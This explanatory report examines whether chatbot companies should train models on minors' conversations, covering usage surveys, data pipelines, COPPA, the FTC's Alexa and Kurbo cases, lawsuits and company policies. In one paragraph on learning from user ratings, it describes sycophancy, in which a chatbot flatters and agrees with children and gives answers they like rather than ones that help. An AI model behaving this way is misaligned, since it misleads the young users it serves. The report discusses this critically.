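# Should conversations with minors be used to train future AI models?

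## How a minor's conversation becomes training data

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are programs that answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which use a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict the next piece of text. Training a model means adjusting its weights by exposing it to data. Much of that data comes from the public web, but chatbot companies also keep records of what people type to their chatbots, and they train later models on some of those records. Many of these users are minors, meaning children (under 13) and teenagers (13 to 17). People disagree over whether companies should train on minors' conversations because the conversations are often private but are also the most direct evidence of what minors want from a chatbot and where it fails them.

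### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 US teenagers and their parents, run in autumn 2025. Of the teenagers, 64% used chatbots, and about three in ten used them daily. Teenagers in the survey had used chatbots to look for information (57%), get help with schoolwork (54%), and get emotional support or advice (12%).

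*AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a report by the US children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, surveyed 1,204 people aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Two thirds had used a chatbot. Among those aged 9 to 12, 58% had, although most of the big companies set a minimum age of 13 or higher. Among respondents who used any kind of AI, 85% used it for schoolwork and 57% for questions about their health or body. Some 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, as had 29% of the youngest group.

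Common Sense Media's 37% is much higher than Pew's 12%, which is about one teenager in eight. Part of the gap exists because Common Sense Media counted only AI users; the share of its whole sample is about 32%. The rest probably comes from the surveys' different ages and dates, and from their wording, since "discussing your feelings" covers more than getting emotional support.

Parents seem to know about only some of their children's chatbot use. In a Pew survey reprinted in The Voice's *How parents manage screen time for kids, AI chatbots*, about one parent in ten said their 5- to 12-year-old ever used a chatbot (around four in ten with a child of 12 or younger said the child used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa). If 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds use chatbots and nobody younger does, the share among all 5- to 12-year-olds should be near 29%. Growth in use between the two surveys may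 explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. This matters for any rule that relies on parents to decide.

### From the log to the dataset

In this invented example, a 12-year-old American girl has a worksheet on ratios due in the morning. She uploads a photo of it to a chatbot and asks for help with question 4. A few messages later she adds that her teacher at Linden Street School will be angry because she got nothing done last night. She says her parents were shouting until late and her father slept in the car. The chatbot explains the ratio and adds a kind sentence about the quarrel, and she taps the thumbs-up button.

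The company now has a log of the conversation. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, gives one of the fuller accounts of what such a log contains: prompts, uploaded files, answers, any feedback, device details and a general location. Before storing the location, Google broadens it to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. That does little to hide this girl's location, because she typed the name of her school.

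The log of a minor's conversation may not show her real age. Companies know when they are dealing with a child on a supervised account. Google, for example, tells families that a parent has to switch on Gemini before a child under 13 can use it through such an account. But if a minor gave a false year of birth, or used a chatbot that needs no account, her chat is mixed in with adults' chats. Every proposal to treat minors' data differently runs into this problem, which companies try to solve with age prediction, estimating from behaviour, text or voice whether a user is a minor. OpenAI does not by default train on conversations in the workspaces it sells to schools and businesses, so the same conversation might be used for training if she had it in a personal account but not in a school-managed one.

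How long a company keeps the log depends on what the company does with it. Google deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. It keeps chats that a human reviewer has read for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original, because it has by then disconnected them from the account. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. De-identification protects the girl from a curious reader, but it also means she can no longer delete her conversation.

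Companies filter conversations before training on them. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises steps to reduce the personal information in training datasets but doesn't list them. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six large US developers as they stood in May 2025 and found that only Microsoft's described removing specific identifiers from chats, such as names, phone numbers and addresses. A filter of that kind would remove the girl's name from the homework chat and might remove the school's. It would leave in the mention of the father asleep in the car, because no list of identifiers covers that detail, and a neighbour who read the passage could probably identify the family. King and colleagues make the general point that when people disclose a fact in conversation, they also disclose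 its causes and circumstances, which a field in a form would not capture.

People also read some of the chats. Google's reviewers judge whether answers are poor, inaccurate or harmful, and write better ones. OpenAI sends selected portions of content to outside contractors, who label or correct examples. A reviewer who came upon the homework chat might rewrite the reply to ask whether the girl feels safe and suggest an adult she could talk to. The new reply would be better, but a stranger would have to read about her parents' quarrel to write it. Google disconnects chats from the account before contractors see them, but the text can still identify the writer. King and colleagues cite journalists who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers routinely saw identifying details, and the journalists were able to identify at least one person.

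### What a company can do with the chat

The homework chat can now go to several places, and an objection that is strong against one use may be weak against another.

**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage. The company breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each error, it adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Formally, training lowers the sum of −log *p*(next token | all earlier tokens) over all the text. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on chatbots and children, gives a reported figure of roughly 10 trillion words for GPT-4, a model from 2023. A 500-word chat would be one part in 20 billion of that text and would add almost nothing to the model, so any value minors' chats have at this stage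 comes from their combined volume.

The risk does not shrink in the same proportion, because in pretraining the model learns to predict the minor's own sentences. OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that models do not store copies of their training data. Yet *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (Addae, Rogachova and colleagues, 2026) lists memorization, a model's ability to reproduce particular passages of its training data, among the main dangers for young users. OpenAI lists users' content as a source of training data but does not specify the stage at which it is used, so outsiders cannot tell whether chats enter pretraining.

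**Fine-tuning** comes later and uses far less data. The company pairs a prompt with a good answer, such as the girl's messages with the reviewer's rewritten reply, and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce that answer. Developers commonly measure errors only on the answer, so the model practises producing the reviewer's text in response to the girl's messages, not the messages themselves. However, each example affects the weights more in a small dataset than in a large one, and if the reviewer's reply mentions Linden Street School, the model is still trained to produce that name.

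**Learning from user ratings** uses her verdict on the chat. Typically the company trains a second model to predict which answers people will rate well, then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score highly. A thumbs-up is meaningless without the conversation around it, so OpenAI reserves the right to train on the entire conversation when a user rates an answer, even if that user has opted out of training. When users who have turned off saved activity give feedback, Google collects their last 24 hours of chats along with it.

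The main danger of ratings is sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user, rather than loss of privacy. The committee traces sycophancy to this kind of training on human feedback. A tired 12-year-old may well prefer the answer that completes her worksheet to the one that makes her work out the ratio, or the one that takes her side against her parents. A model trained on enough such ratings will give children the answers they like, even when those answers don't help them.

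**Safety classifiers** are smaller models that flag content or users, such as messages that show signs of self-harm or users who seem to be under 18. Companies train them on labeled examples, and the homework chat could be labeled both "probably a child" and "trouble at home". Because a classifier outputs only a label or a score, it can't repeat her story to another user. But the conversations most useful for training it are the most sensitive ones, and its purpose is to infer things about people, which is a form of profiling. Companies have long treated this use as special. Google lists updating its safety classifiers among its reasons for processing chats, and an earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* let the company train its safety team's models on flagged conversations when other training required users to opt in.

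**Test sets** are conversations that a company keeps aside and runs each new model on to see whether it answers well. The homework chat would make a good test, since a weak model will solve question 4 and ignore the rest. Testing doesn't change the model's weights, so the model learns nothing about the girl. But the company has to keep her chat for as long as the test is useful, and staff will go on reading it. Because testing is not strictly training, a rule that bans only training would not cover it.

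### Memory and monitoring

Two other practices are easy to confuse with training. One is memory, in which the company saves notes or past chats and adds them to the model's input when the user returns. A chatbot with memory might ask the girl a week later whether things are calmer at home. The bill before the California committee calls this "persistent conversational memory" and defines it as using information from earlier interactions in later ones. Memory doesn't change the model's weights or the answers other users get. Deleting the notes is straightforward because they are ordinary stored text. Gemini users, for example, can open and edit a summary of what the system has saved about them.

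In abuse monitoring, software or staff check logs for crime, self-harm or breaches of the rules. This continues even when a user opts out of training. Google keeps chats for 72 hours even from users who have declined to have their activity saved, and human reviewers may read them to protect users or the public. OpenAI allows staff and contractors to look at conversations to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models.

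Training differs from both because it is hard to reverse. Anthropic, which does not accept users under 18, says in *How long do you store my data?* that a deleted chat leaves its storage within 30 days and will not enter future training, but remains part of any model already trained on it and of any training run in progress. A parent who discovers the homework chat after a month can have the log erased, but the chat's effects on the weights are mixed with those of all the other training data, and no one can simply look up the child's share and remove it.

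### Ages 13, 16 and 18

The girl in the example is 12. At 13, she would fall outside the main American law on children's data, and many chatbots would accept her as a user. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a parent to authorise data processing that rests on consent if the user is under 16, though member states may lower that age to 13. The California bill, as it stood in July 2026, also used 16, requiring a control that would let parents disable access for anyone younger. Some companies use 18, the age of adulthood. Microsoft told its users in 2025 that it did not train its Copilot chatbot on signed-in users under 18. A 15-year-old American is therefore still a minor but is not covered by the federal children's law.

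That federal law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, or COPPA. The Federal Trade Commission carries it out through a regulation, most recently revised in the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). COPPA covers online services directed at children under 13 and other services whose operators know they are collecting a child's data, so it might not cover a general-purpose chatbot if the girl had given a false age. A covered company must obtain verifiable parental consent before it collects, uses or discloses a child's personal information, and must take reasonable steps to ensure that the person consenting is the child's parent, for example by checking a payment card or an identity document. Under eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*, from the government's current online edition of federal regulations, the company may keep the information only as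 long as is reasonably necessary for the specific purpose for which it was collected, and never indefinitely. It must also publish a written retention policy. Under eCFR's *Right of parent to review personal information provided by a child*, parents can ask what the company holds, refuse further use and have the data deleted.

### The question and four answers

"Should companies train on minors' conversations?" is too vague to answer without more detail. It doesn't specify the minors' ages, and a 9-year-old and a 17-year-old differ in legal status and judgement. The data may be typed text, a voice recording, a photograph or just a thumbs-up. The company that runs the service may train on the data itself, which is called first-party training, or pass it to someone else. The data may be used to train a general model or a safety classifier, or for testing. Permission could come from the minor,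 a parent or both, or the company may have no permission at all.

It is unclear whether minors understand that chatbots might use what people tell them for training. In the Common Sense Media survey, 71% correctly judged that they might, but only 24% were definite about it.

People give four main answers to whether companies should train AI models on minors' conversations. The most permissive is that companies may do so, as they do with adults' conversations, unless the minor or a parent opts out. The strictest is that companies should never do so for any purpose, even with consent. A third is that companies may do so only if a parent, or a teenager old enough to choose, opts in. The fourth is that companies may use these conversations only for safety work, such as building a classifier that detects self-harm.

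## The Alexa case: children's recordings kept to improve a voice assistant

American regulators have already acted against one company that used recordings of children to improve its product. On 31 May 2023 the Department of Justice, acting for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sued Amazon over Alexa, the voice assistant in its Echo smart speakers. Amazon's lawyers had signed a settlement a week earlier, so there was no trial, and most of what the public knows about the case comes from the government's allegations. Advocacy groups including the Center for Digital Democracy and Fairplay had asked the FTC to investigate in 2019, according to EPIC, a US privacy organisation.

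### What Alexa recorded and how long Amazon kept it

When an Echo speaker detects its wake word, usually "Alexa", it records what follows and saves both the audio and a written transcript. In May 2018 Amazon began selling Alexa products for children, including a $70 speaker and a subscription with audiobooks and voice-controlled games. To use them, a parent had to set up a profile with the child's name, birth date and gender, so Amazon knew that these users were children. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), more than 800,000 children under 13 had such profiles. Amazon linked their recordings to the profiles with persistent identifiers, which are codes that let a company recognise the same user over time.

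By default Amazon kept the recordings and transcripts forever, even when a child had not used the profile for years. Until September 2019, a parent who wanted them deleted had to go through Amazon's deletion pages or contact customer service. That month, two months after the FTC first demanded information from the company, Amazon began letting users choose automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months, but it kept indefinite storage as the default.

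Amazon gave three reasons for keeping children's recordings: to respond to their commands, to let parents review them, and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The department rejected all three. Alexa needs a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request. Parents may want to review old recordings, but that hardly requires Amazon to store them forever. On the third reason, which matters most for training, the department only asserted that improving Alexa did not reasonably require indefinite storage, and it never said how long would have been reasonable.

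The COPPA rule lets a company keep a child's recording only as long as it needs it for a specific purpose. Amazon has a fair case that it still needs old recordings, since engineers can reuse them each time they train a new model. But product improvement never ends, so if it justified keeping a recording, the company could keep it indefinitely and the rule would set no real time limit.

### Why the recordings were valuable

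Engineers commonly train speech recognition models on audio paired with the correct words. If most of the audio comes from adults, the model has few examples of a six-year-old's higher voice and developing pronunciation, so it will tend to make more mistakes with her speech. The department alleged that children's speech patterns and accents differ from adults', and that the recordings were therefore a "valuable data bank" for teaching Alexa to understand children.

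Transcripts show what children ask for and how they phrase it, though they can't teach a model how a child sounds. According to the complaint, Amazon used both audio and transcripts to refine voice recognition and natural language processing, the software that works out what a request means. A typed conversation with a chatbot is in effect a transcript, so the allegations about transcripts apply to chatbots more directly than those about voices.

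Children presumably benefited too, if Alexa understood them better. The FTC described the benefit as one to Amazon's "bottom line at the expense of children's privacy". Its complaint mentioned benefits to users only in the general language of the legal test for an unfair practice, alleging that they did not outweigh the injury. The case never reached trial, so nobody had to measure the benefits or the injury.

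### Deleted recordings and surviving transcripts

Amazon told parents that they could delete their children's voice recordings at any time. But until mid-2019, its systems deleted the audio and kept the transcript in other data stores, where staff could still use it to improve products. The play button and the written text both disappeared from the parent's screen, which suggested that Amazon had deleted the transcript as well as the audio.

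The department similarly charged that Amazon kept location data that users of the Alexa phone app had asked it to delete. Amazon first discovered the problem in February 2018, wrongly recorded it as fixed that October, and was still finding deletion errors in early 2022. Although this part of the case wasn't specifically about children, it shows that even a very large company can lose track of copies of user data, and a company that trains on such data is likely to make many copies.

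Between August 2018 and September 2019, 30,000 Amazon employees could open Alexa users' voice recordings, though about half had no business need to and many did not work on Alexa products. These were adults' recordings as well as children's, and the 30,000 includes everyone with access, whether or not they listened.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon denied breaking the law. It said it had discussed its approach to COPPA with the FTC before launching the children's service, and that it required verifiable parental consent before a child could use it. Parents could delete recordings and transcripts, or choose not to have any saved. Amazon said it kept recordings until parents deleted them, both to let parents see how their children used Alexa and "to provide and improve our services". A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the settlement required "a small modification to our already strong practices".

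Amazon's reply is stronger on consent than on deletion. None of the complaint's four counts alleges that Amazon failed to ask parents first. Amazon described the deletion controls it offered in 2023 but did not explain why it had kept transcripts before mid-2019.

### What Amazon had to do

Amazon paid a civil penalty of $25 million under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), which the court entered that July. The penalty was about $31 for each child profile, or roughly 35 minutes of Amazon's sales at its annual revenue of more than $380 billion.

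Amazon also had to find every child profile that had gone unused for 18 months or more. Within 90 days of finding one, it had to delete the child's personal information, unless a parent asked to keep it or the child started using the profile again. It must also delete a child's information whenever a parent asks, and any user's voice recordings, transcripts or app location data whenever that user asks.

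Once Amazon has processed a deletion under these duties, it may not use the deleted information to create or improve any "Data Product", which the order defines to include any model, derived data or other tool. The clause cites the wrong paragraphs for two of the deletion duties, apparently because of a numbering error, but its meaning is clear enough. The ban does not cover recordings on an active profile if no parent has asked for their deletion. The FTC announced that Amazon could not use "such data to train its algorithms", which is easy to misread as a ban on training with children's voices in general.

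**Amazon did not have to destroy any trained model.** The order expressly lets it keep using models created before it processes a deletion, which favours a company that trains quickly. Suppose Amazon trained a speech model on a boy's recordings in February and his mother asked for their deletion in March. Amazon could not use the recordings to train a new model in April, but it could keep the February model, including whatever that model had learned from him.

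The order also leaves a gap for data without identifiers, because it does not count a transcript as voice information if Amazon cannot reasonably link it to other personal information. A child's audio still counts as personal information because it contains the child's voice, but a transcript that Amazon has separated from every identifier might not, even if its wording could identify the family. The order requires Amazon to run a privacy programme for 20 years, but that programme covers location data, not children's recordings.

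### What the regulators said about machine learning

FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya issued a separate statement, which Chair Lina Khan and Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter joined. Meyer (2023), in *Amazon’s Ring and Alexa privacy charges include lessons*, quotes its central line: "Machine learning is no excuse to break the law." The three commissioners argued that a legal ban on indefinite retention still applies when a business claims it needs the data to improve its algorithms. In their view, a company must lawfully collect and keep the data it uses for training.

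That position leaves room for lawful training. Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, sounded stricter, but he too was talking about indefinite retention. He said COPPA does not let companies keep children's data forever, "certainly not to train their algorithms". Tessa Gorman, the acting US attorney in Seattle, said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* that some parents might be delighted to have the recordings saved, but that the decision should be theirs and not Amazon's.

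### What the case establishes

Amazon settled the case, so no judge decided whether it had broken the law. The judge's order binds Amazon, but in it Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Another company could still contest the government's reading of COPPA in court. The case does show how the government reads the law and what it is prepared to sue over.

The government's position is that a company may not keep children's recordings indefinitely by default, even to improve its product. In 2023 the rule required only that storage be reasonably necessary, but the 2025 revision forbids indefinite storage outright. A parent's request to delete a recording covers the transcript as well as the audio, and the FTC told other businesses to check backups and separate databases too. A company that offers a delete button but quietly keeps a usable copy has misled its users, whether they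 are adults or children.

The case does not establish that training on a child's recordings is unlawful when a parent has validly consented, and the government never alleged that it was. A company that told parents plainly about training, got their consent, used the recordings for a stated period and then deleted them would have done none of the things alleged in the complaint. The FTC came closest to an argument about consent in its business guidance, which linked Amazon's incomplete notice about deletion to the COPPA section on notice and consent. One could argue from this that a parent who agrees because of a false promise has not really agreed. The government did not bring that claim, and winning it would not have shown that consent can never be enough.

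The case also does not help much with teenagers. Neither COPPA nor the duty to delete inactive profiles covers them, so they had only the same protection as adults, the general law against unfair and deceptive practices.

### Cases in which companies had to destroy models

A year earlier, the FTC had obtained a harsher remedy in a smaller case. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a weight-loss app called Kurbo for children as young as eight. According to the FTC, the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim to be over 13, and hundreds of users kept their access after later changing their birth dates to show that they were younger. The company also kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete the data. The 2022 settlement imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required WW and its subsidiary to delete the data they had collected illegally and destroy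 any algorithms derived from it. The companies could keep data from children who used the app afterwards for no more than a year after the child's last use.

This was a model deletion order, which requires a company to destroy models built with unlawfully held data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identifies it as the first in a COPPA case. The order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the children's information. Its practical effect is hard to judge because, as JD Supra pointed out, nothing indicated which algorithms, if any, it would affect.

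Kurbo had to destroy its models and Amazon did not, even though the FTC was willing to make such a demand of a large company. On the day it announced the Alexa settlement, the FTC also announced one requiring Ring, Amazon's home-camera subsidiary, to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. Meyer lists Cambridge Analytica and the photo app company Everalbum among the earlier targets of such orders.

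A likely reason is that the companies went wrong at different points. Kurbo allegedly had no valid parental consent when it collected the data, so anything it built from that data was tainted from the start. Amazon had asked parents first, and the government objected that it kept the recordings too long. At least some of what Alexa learned from children must have come from recordings that Amazon held lawfully at the time. Destroying Alexa's speech models would also have affected millions of adult users, because Amazon could not simply have removed what the models learned from children. If this explanation is right, a chatbot company that trains on children's chats without asking parents is closer to Kurbo's position than to Amazon's.

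### Private suits over voice assistants

Families have sued the makers of all three big American voice assistants, and none of the suits produced a ruling on training.

The Alexa suit, filed in 2019, was the only one of the three brought solely on behalf of children. Parents alleged that Amazon violated privacy laws in eight states by capturing their children's voiceprints, digital records that can identify a speaker, without permission. Amazon tried to move the dispute to private arbitration because the parents had agreed to it when they set up Alexa. The trial judge refused, and an appeals court upheld the decision, reasoning that the children's claims did not depend on their parents' contracts. The families withdrew the suit in December 2021, before the judge had decided whether they could represent other children. According to MediaPost's *Amazon And Families End Privacy Battle Over 'Voiceprint'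 Collection*, neither side disclosed whether any money changed hands.

The arbitration ruling may matter more than how the suit ended. A parent who accepts a company's terms does not necessarily give up the child's own right to sue, which is a risk for any company that relies on that acceptance. But the ruling's reach is limited because the appeals court applied Washington State law and issued an unpublished opinion, as *Amazon Can’t Force Arbitration of Minors’ Privacy Lawsuit Over Alexa Recordings* (2021), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains.

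The suits against Google and Apple concerned recordings that the assistants made by mistake. Each suit had a minor among its named plaintiffs, but both settlements cover users of every age. In the Google case, the plaintiffs alleged that devices sometimes recorded without the wake phrase to gather data for improving speech recognition, and that outside contractors received some recordings. Google denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $68 million, and a judge gave the settlement final approval on 13 October 2026. About 1.49 million people filed claims. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) puts the expected payments at $18 to $56 for people who bought a device and $2 to $10 for those who claim only that Google recorded them. Earlier in the case, the court had refused to let users sue as a group over recordings that reached human reviewers, which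 makes privacy claims worth a few dollars per person very hard to bring to trial.

Apple settled a lawsuit over Siri for $95 million. *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) dates final approval to 22 September 2025, although the users' lawyers date it to October. Before approval, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the terms required Apple to confirm it had deleted Siri recordings collected before October 2019 and to provide a web page explaining more fully what users agree to when they opt in to helping improve Siri.

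### The FTC's questions to chatbot companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to report on their practices with chatbots that act as companions. Davis+Gilbert, a law firm, lists the companies as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked what they do to limit harm to children, how they enforce age restrictions, and what they tell users and parents about data collection. According to its announcement, it also asked how they "use or share personal information obtained through users' conversations with the chatbots", which is broad enough to cover training.

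Unlike the Alexa case, the inquiry concerns teenagers as well as children. The companies had 45 days to respond after receiving the orders, according to PPC Land. The commissioners approved the orders 3–0, and Chairman Andrew Ferguson described the inquiry as a study that would help the agency understand how AI companies develop their products and protect children. The orders required the seven companies to provide information, but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law or require any of the companies to stop training on minors' conversations.

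## The view that minors' chats may be used unless someone opts out

Under an opt-out rule, a company may train on a minor's conversations until the minor or a parent tells it to stop. OpenAI applies this rule to teenagers, and Meta and Amazon probably do too. The companies say little publicly in its defense, but there is a reasonable case for it, which starts with what happens to users whose conversations are left out of training.

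### What a model misses without minors

Training lowers a model's average error across its data. If minors write a share *p* of the conversations, training lowers roughly

(1 − *p*) × error on adults' chats + *p* × error on minors' chats.

If the company removes minors' chats, *p* becomes zero. The model then improves on minors' messages only as far as they resemble adults' messages.

Adults' chats can often teach a model what it needs to answer minors, since a question about ratios looks much the same at 12 and at 40. But if, to use invented numbers, adults who type "I want to disappear" are joking 90% of the time and teenagers only 50% of the time, a model trained on adults' chats would learn to treat the phrase as a joke nine times out of ten. It would do so even with teenagers, half of whom mean it. Amazon had a similar reason for wanting children's recordings.

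Adding teenagers' chats would not automatically fix this. If teenagers wrote a tenth of the chats and the model could not distinguish them from other users, its estimate would fall only from 90% to 86%. To get close to the right answer for teenagers, it would have to infer from other clues that the writer was a teenager. Part of the benefit therefore depends on the model getting better at inferring users' ages, which is a form of profiling.

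The California Chamber of Commerce made this argument in 2024 when it opposed AB 2877, a state bill to stop developers from training AI on the personal information of anyone under 16 without opt-in consent. Parents would have decided for children under 13, while older users would have decided for themselves. CalChamber (2024) objected that "access to data specific to children and teens is essential" for tools that help young people with the risks of their age. The bill stalled in committee that August.

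Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, had already agreed that some beneficial AI needs children's data, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2877 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). But she wanted developers to get permission first and then de-identify and aggregate the data. The two sides disagreed more about whether the company or the family should have to act than about whether the data was useful.

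Microsoft makes a more general version of the argument, telling Copilot users that more diverse conversations help its models understand regional languages, cultural references and trending topics. That should apply to teenagers' slang too. Yet Microsoft does not train on the chats of signed-in users under 18. Presumably it decided that the legal and privacy risks outweighed the benefit, or that it could learn about teenagers in other ways.

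Models can also learn from what minors write on the public web. In 2025 a coalition of technology trade groups opposed AB 1064, a later bill by Bauer-Kahan that would have restricted training certain AI products on minors' data. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the coalition argued that developers cannot review every item they scrape, and that bulk scraping will almost certainly pick up minors' personal information. Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove the training provisions. The coalition was probably right about scraping, but this weakens the case for using chats, because a model that isn't trained on minors' chats will still have been trained on a good deal of their writing. Public posts are an imperfect substitute, since teenagers ask chatbots things they would never post. There is little evidence on how much the chats add.

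### The case against asking first

The argument so far supports using minors' chats, but it doesn't show that an opt-out rule is better than asking for permission. The best reason not to ask is that the families who said yes would be unusual. A parent going through a divorce is less likely than a calmer one to read an email about model training and give permission. An opt-in dataset would probably contain too few conversations from troubled homes, where good answers from a chatbot matter most.

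An opt-out rule keeps more conversations from families under strain, but largely because they never noticed the setting. A company could instead recruit a representative group of families and pay them for their conversations, though that would cost more and would still miss those who refused.

CalChamber also objected that AB 2877 would force companies either to verify users' ages or to stop training on personal information altogether. A single rule for everyone, whether opt-out or opt-in, avoids this problem because the company doesn't need to know who is a minor. King and colleagues recommend an opt-in rule for everyone.

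Defenders can also point out that the chance of a model repeating any one chat among billions to a stranger is probably small. But one chat also adds very little to the model, so the company loses almost nothing if a single teenager refuses. A leak would harm one family, even though all users share the benefits of training.

### Teenagers' own say

Older teenagers have some claim to make this decision themselves. A 16-year-old who asks a chatbot about her sexuality may be happy for the company to train on the conversation but unwilling to ask her father for permission, because he might ask what she talks about. An opt-out rule lets her take part without telling anyone, whereas a ban would exclude her and a parental consent rule would leave the decision to her father.

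Trade groups have appealed to minors' rights, though not on the subject of training. *FLOOR ALERT*, a lobbying note against AB 1064 from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that minors, including 16- and 17-year-olds, have a constitutional right to receive information. That supports a teenager's right to get answers from a chatbot, but it doesn't establish that the company may train on her questions. Microsoft already gives teenagers answers without training on their chats.

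Respect for a teenager's autonomy supports letting her opt in just as much as letting her opt out, and opting in would express her choice more clearly. Autonomy is a reason not to ban the use of her chats or leave the decision entirely to her parents, but it is not a reason to treat her failure to opt out as consent.

### What the Stanford study found

The Stanford study by King and colleagues is the fullest comparison of company policies. They chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because all six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They started from each company's main privacy policy and followed its links. Where those policies weren't specific enough, they opened an account to find the terms shown during sign-up and in the settings. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second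 team member reviewed each person's work.

All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include chats from teenagers, whom the study calls children. Of the four, Google trained on a teenager's chats only if the teenager opted in. The other three, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, did not explain how they treated teenagers' data, and the researchers inferred that they handled it like adults' data. That inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a written statement.

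The evidence on Amazon is the weakest. King and colleagues write that Amazon accepts users from 13, but their summary table lists it as not accepting teenagers. Amazon's privacy policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot. In that notice, Amazon reserves the right to keep interactions and use them to improve its AI models.

The study did not cover xAI, Snap, or Character.AI, whose companion chatbots are popular with teenagers. The FTC has since questioned all three about their chatbots.

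Most of the policies in the study date from May 2025, and several things have changed since then. OpenAI has introduced parental controls, and its *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* confirms that training is on by default for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. Google has opened Gemini to children under 13, and Digital Watch's *Gemini AI now accessible to kids via Family Link* reports that Google says it will not train models on their data. Anthropic used to train on chats only if users opted in, but it switched to an opt-out rule on 25 September 2025, according to Wheeler (2025) in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Microsoft released a new Copilot app with separate privacy terms in August 2026, so the table below shows the exclusion of minors it published for the older app.

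| Company and chatbot | Minimum age | Does it train on minors' chats? | Who can switch training off? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 13 | Yes, by default | The parent if accounts are linked; otherwise the teenager | OpenAI; King and colleagues |
| Google (Gemini) | None, if a parent enables it for a child under 13 | Under 13: no. Teenagers: only if they opt in (2025) | The teenager | Digital Watch; King and colleagues |
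| Meta (Meta AI) | 13 | Probably, by default (2025) | No clear way to opt out | King and colleagues |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | 13 | No, if the user is signed in as under 18 | Already off | Microsoft |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 18 | Only if a minor uses an adult account | The account holder | King and colleagues; Wheeler |
| Amazon (Nova) | 13 or 18 (the study is inconsistent) | Probably, if it admits them (2025) | No stated way to opt out | King and colleagues |

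### How the controls work at OpenAI and Google

On ChatGPT, a parent and a teenager can link their accounts if both agree. The parent can then turn off "Improve the model for everyone", the setting that controls whether the teenager's chats are used for training. While the accounts are linked, the teenager cannot change settings that the parent manages. The parent cannot read the teenager's chats.

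If a 17-year-old objects to training but his mother has left it on, he has to persuade her or unlink their accounts. If he unlinks them, OpenAI notifies her, and she stops receiving the alerts it may send when its reviewers find a serious self-harm concern. A rule based on teenagers' autonomy would instead let either of them refuse. OpenAI is more cautious about what teenagers see than about training on their chats, since both training and its filter for sensitive content are on by default.

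Google's terms for supervised accounts are harder to interpret. Its privacy notice for children under 13 lets it use a child's information to improve its services and develop new ones, which is broad enough to include training. But Google also says, more specifically, that it will not train on their Gemini data. This is consistent with how the product works, because adults allow training through a setting called Keep Activity, which Google does not offer to children under 13.

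Feedback may be an exception. Google encourages families to report bad answers. When ordinary users send feedback, Google collects their recent chats with it and may use them to improve its machine learning, even when Keep Activity is off. If the same rule covers supervised accounts, a child who reports a frightening answer could send Google a day of her conversations. The settings also allow Google to anonymise any user's chats and use the data to improve its services.

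Google (2024) kept the activity setting off for teenagers until they turned it on, while adults had it on by default. This matches what King and colleagues found a few months later. Google could therefore run a popular chatbot while requiring teenagers to opt in.

### Whether leaving a setting alone is a choice

King and colleagues cite research showing that most people keep whatever default they get, so their settings don't reliably reflect what they want. Anthropic's change of default illustrates why defaults matter to companies. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as giving users a choice, but they already had one, and the new policy changed what happened to those who didn't make it.

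Minors are probably even less likely than adults to choose deliberately, since few of those Common Sense Media surveyed were sure that chatbots might train on what people tell them. King and colleagues also object to the name "Improve the model for everyone", which they think makes people feel guilty about opting out.

Companies are more careful with some other users and data. They generally exclude business customers' data from training unless the customer agrees, and Google promises schools not to train its general models on their content without permission. Google also leaves training on Gemini voice recordings off by default, even for adults, although a typed account of a family quarrel can reveal more than a recording of someone asking for a song.

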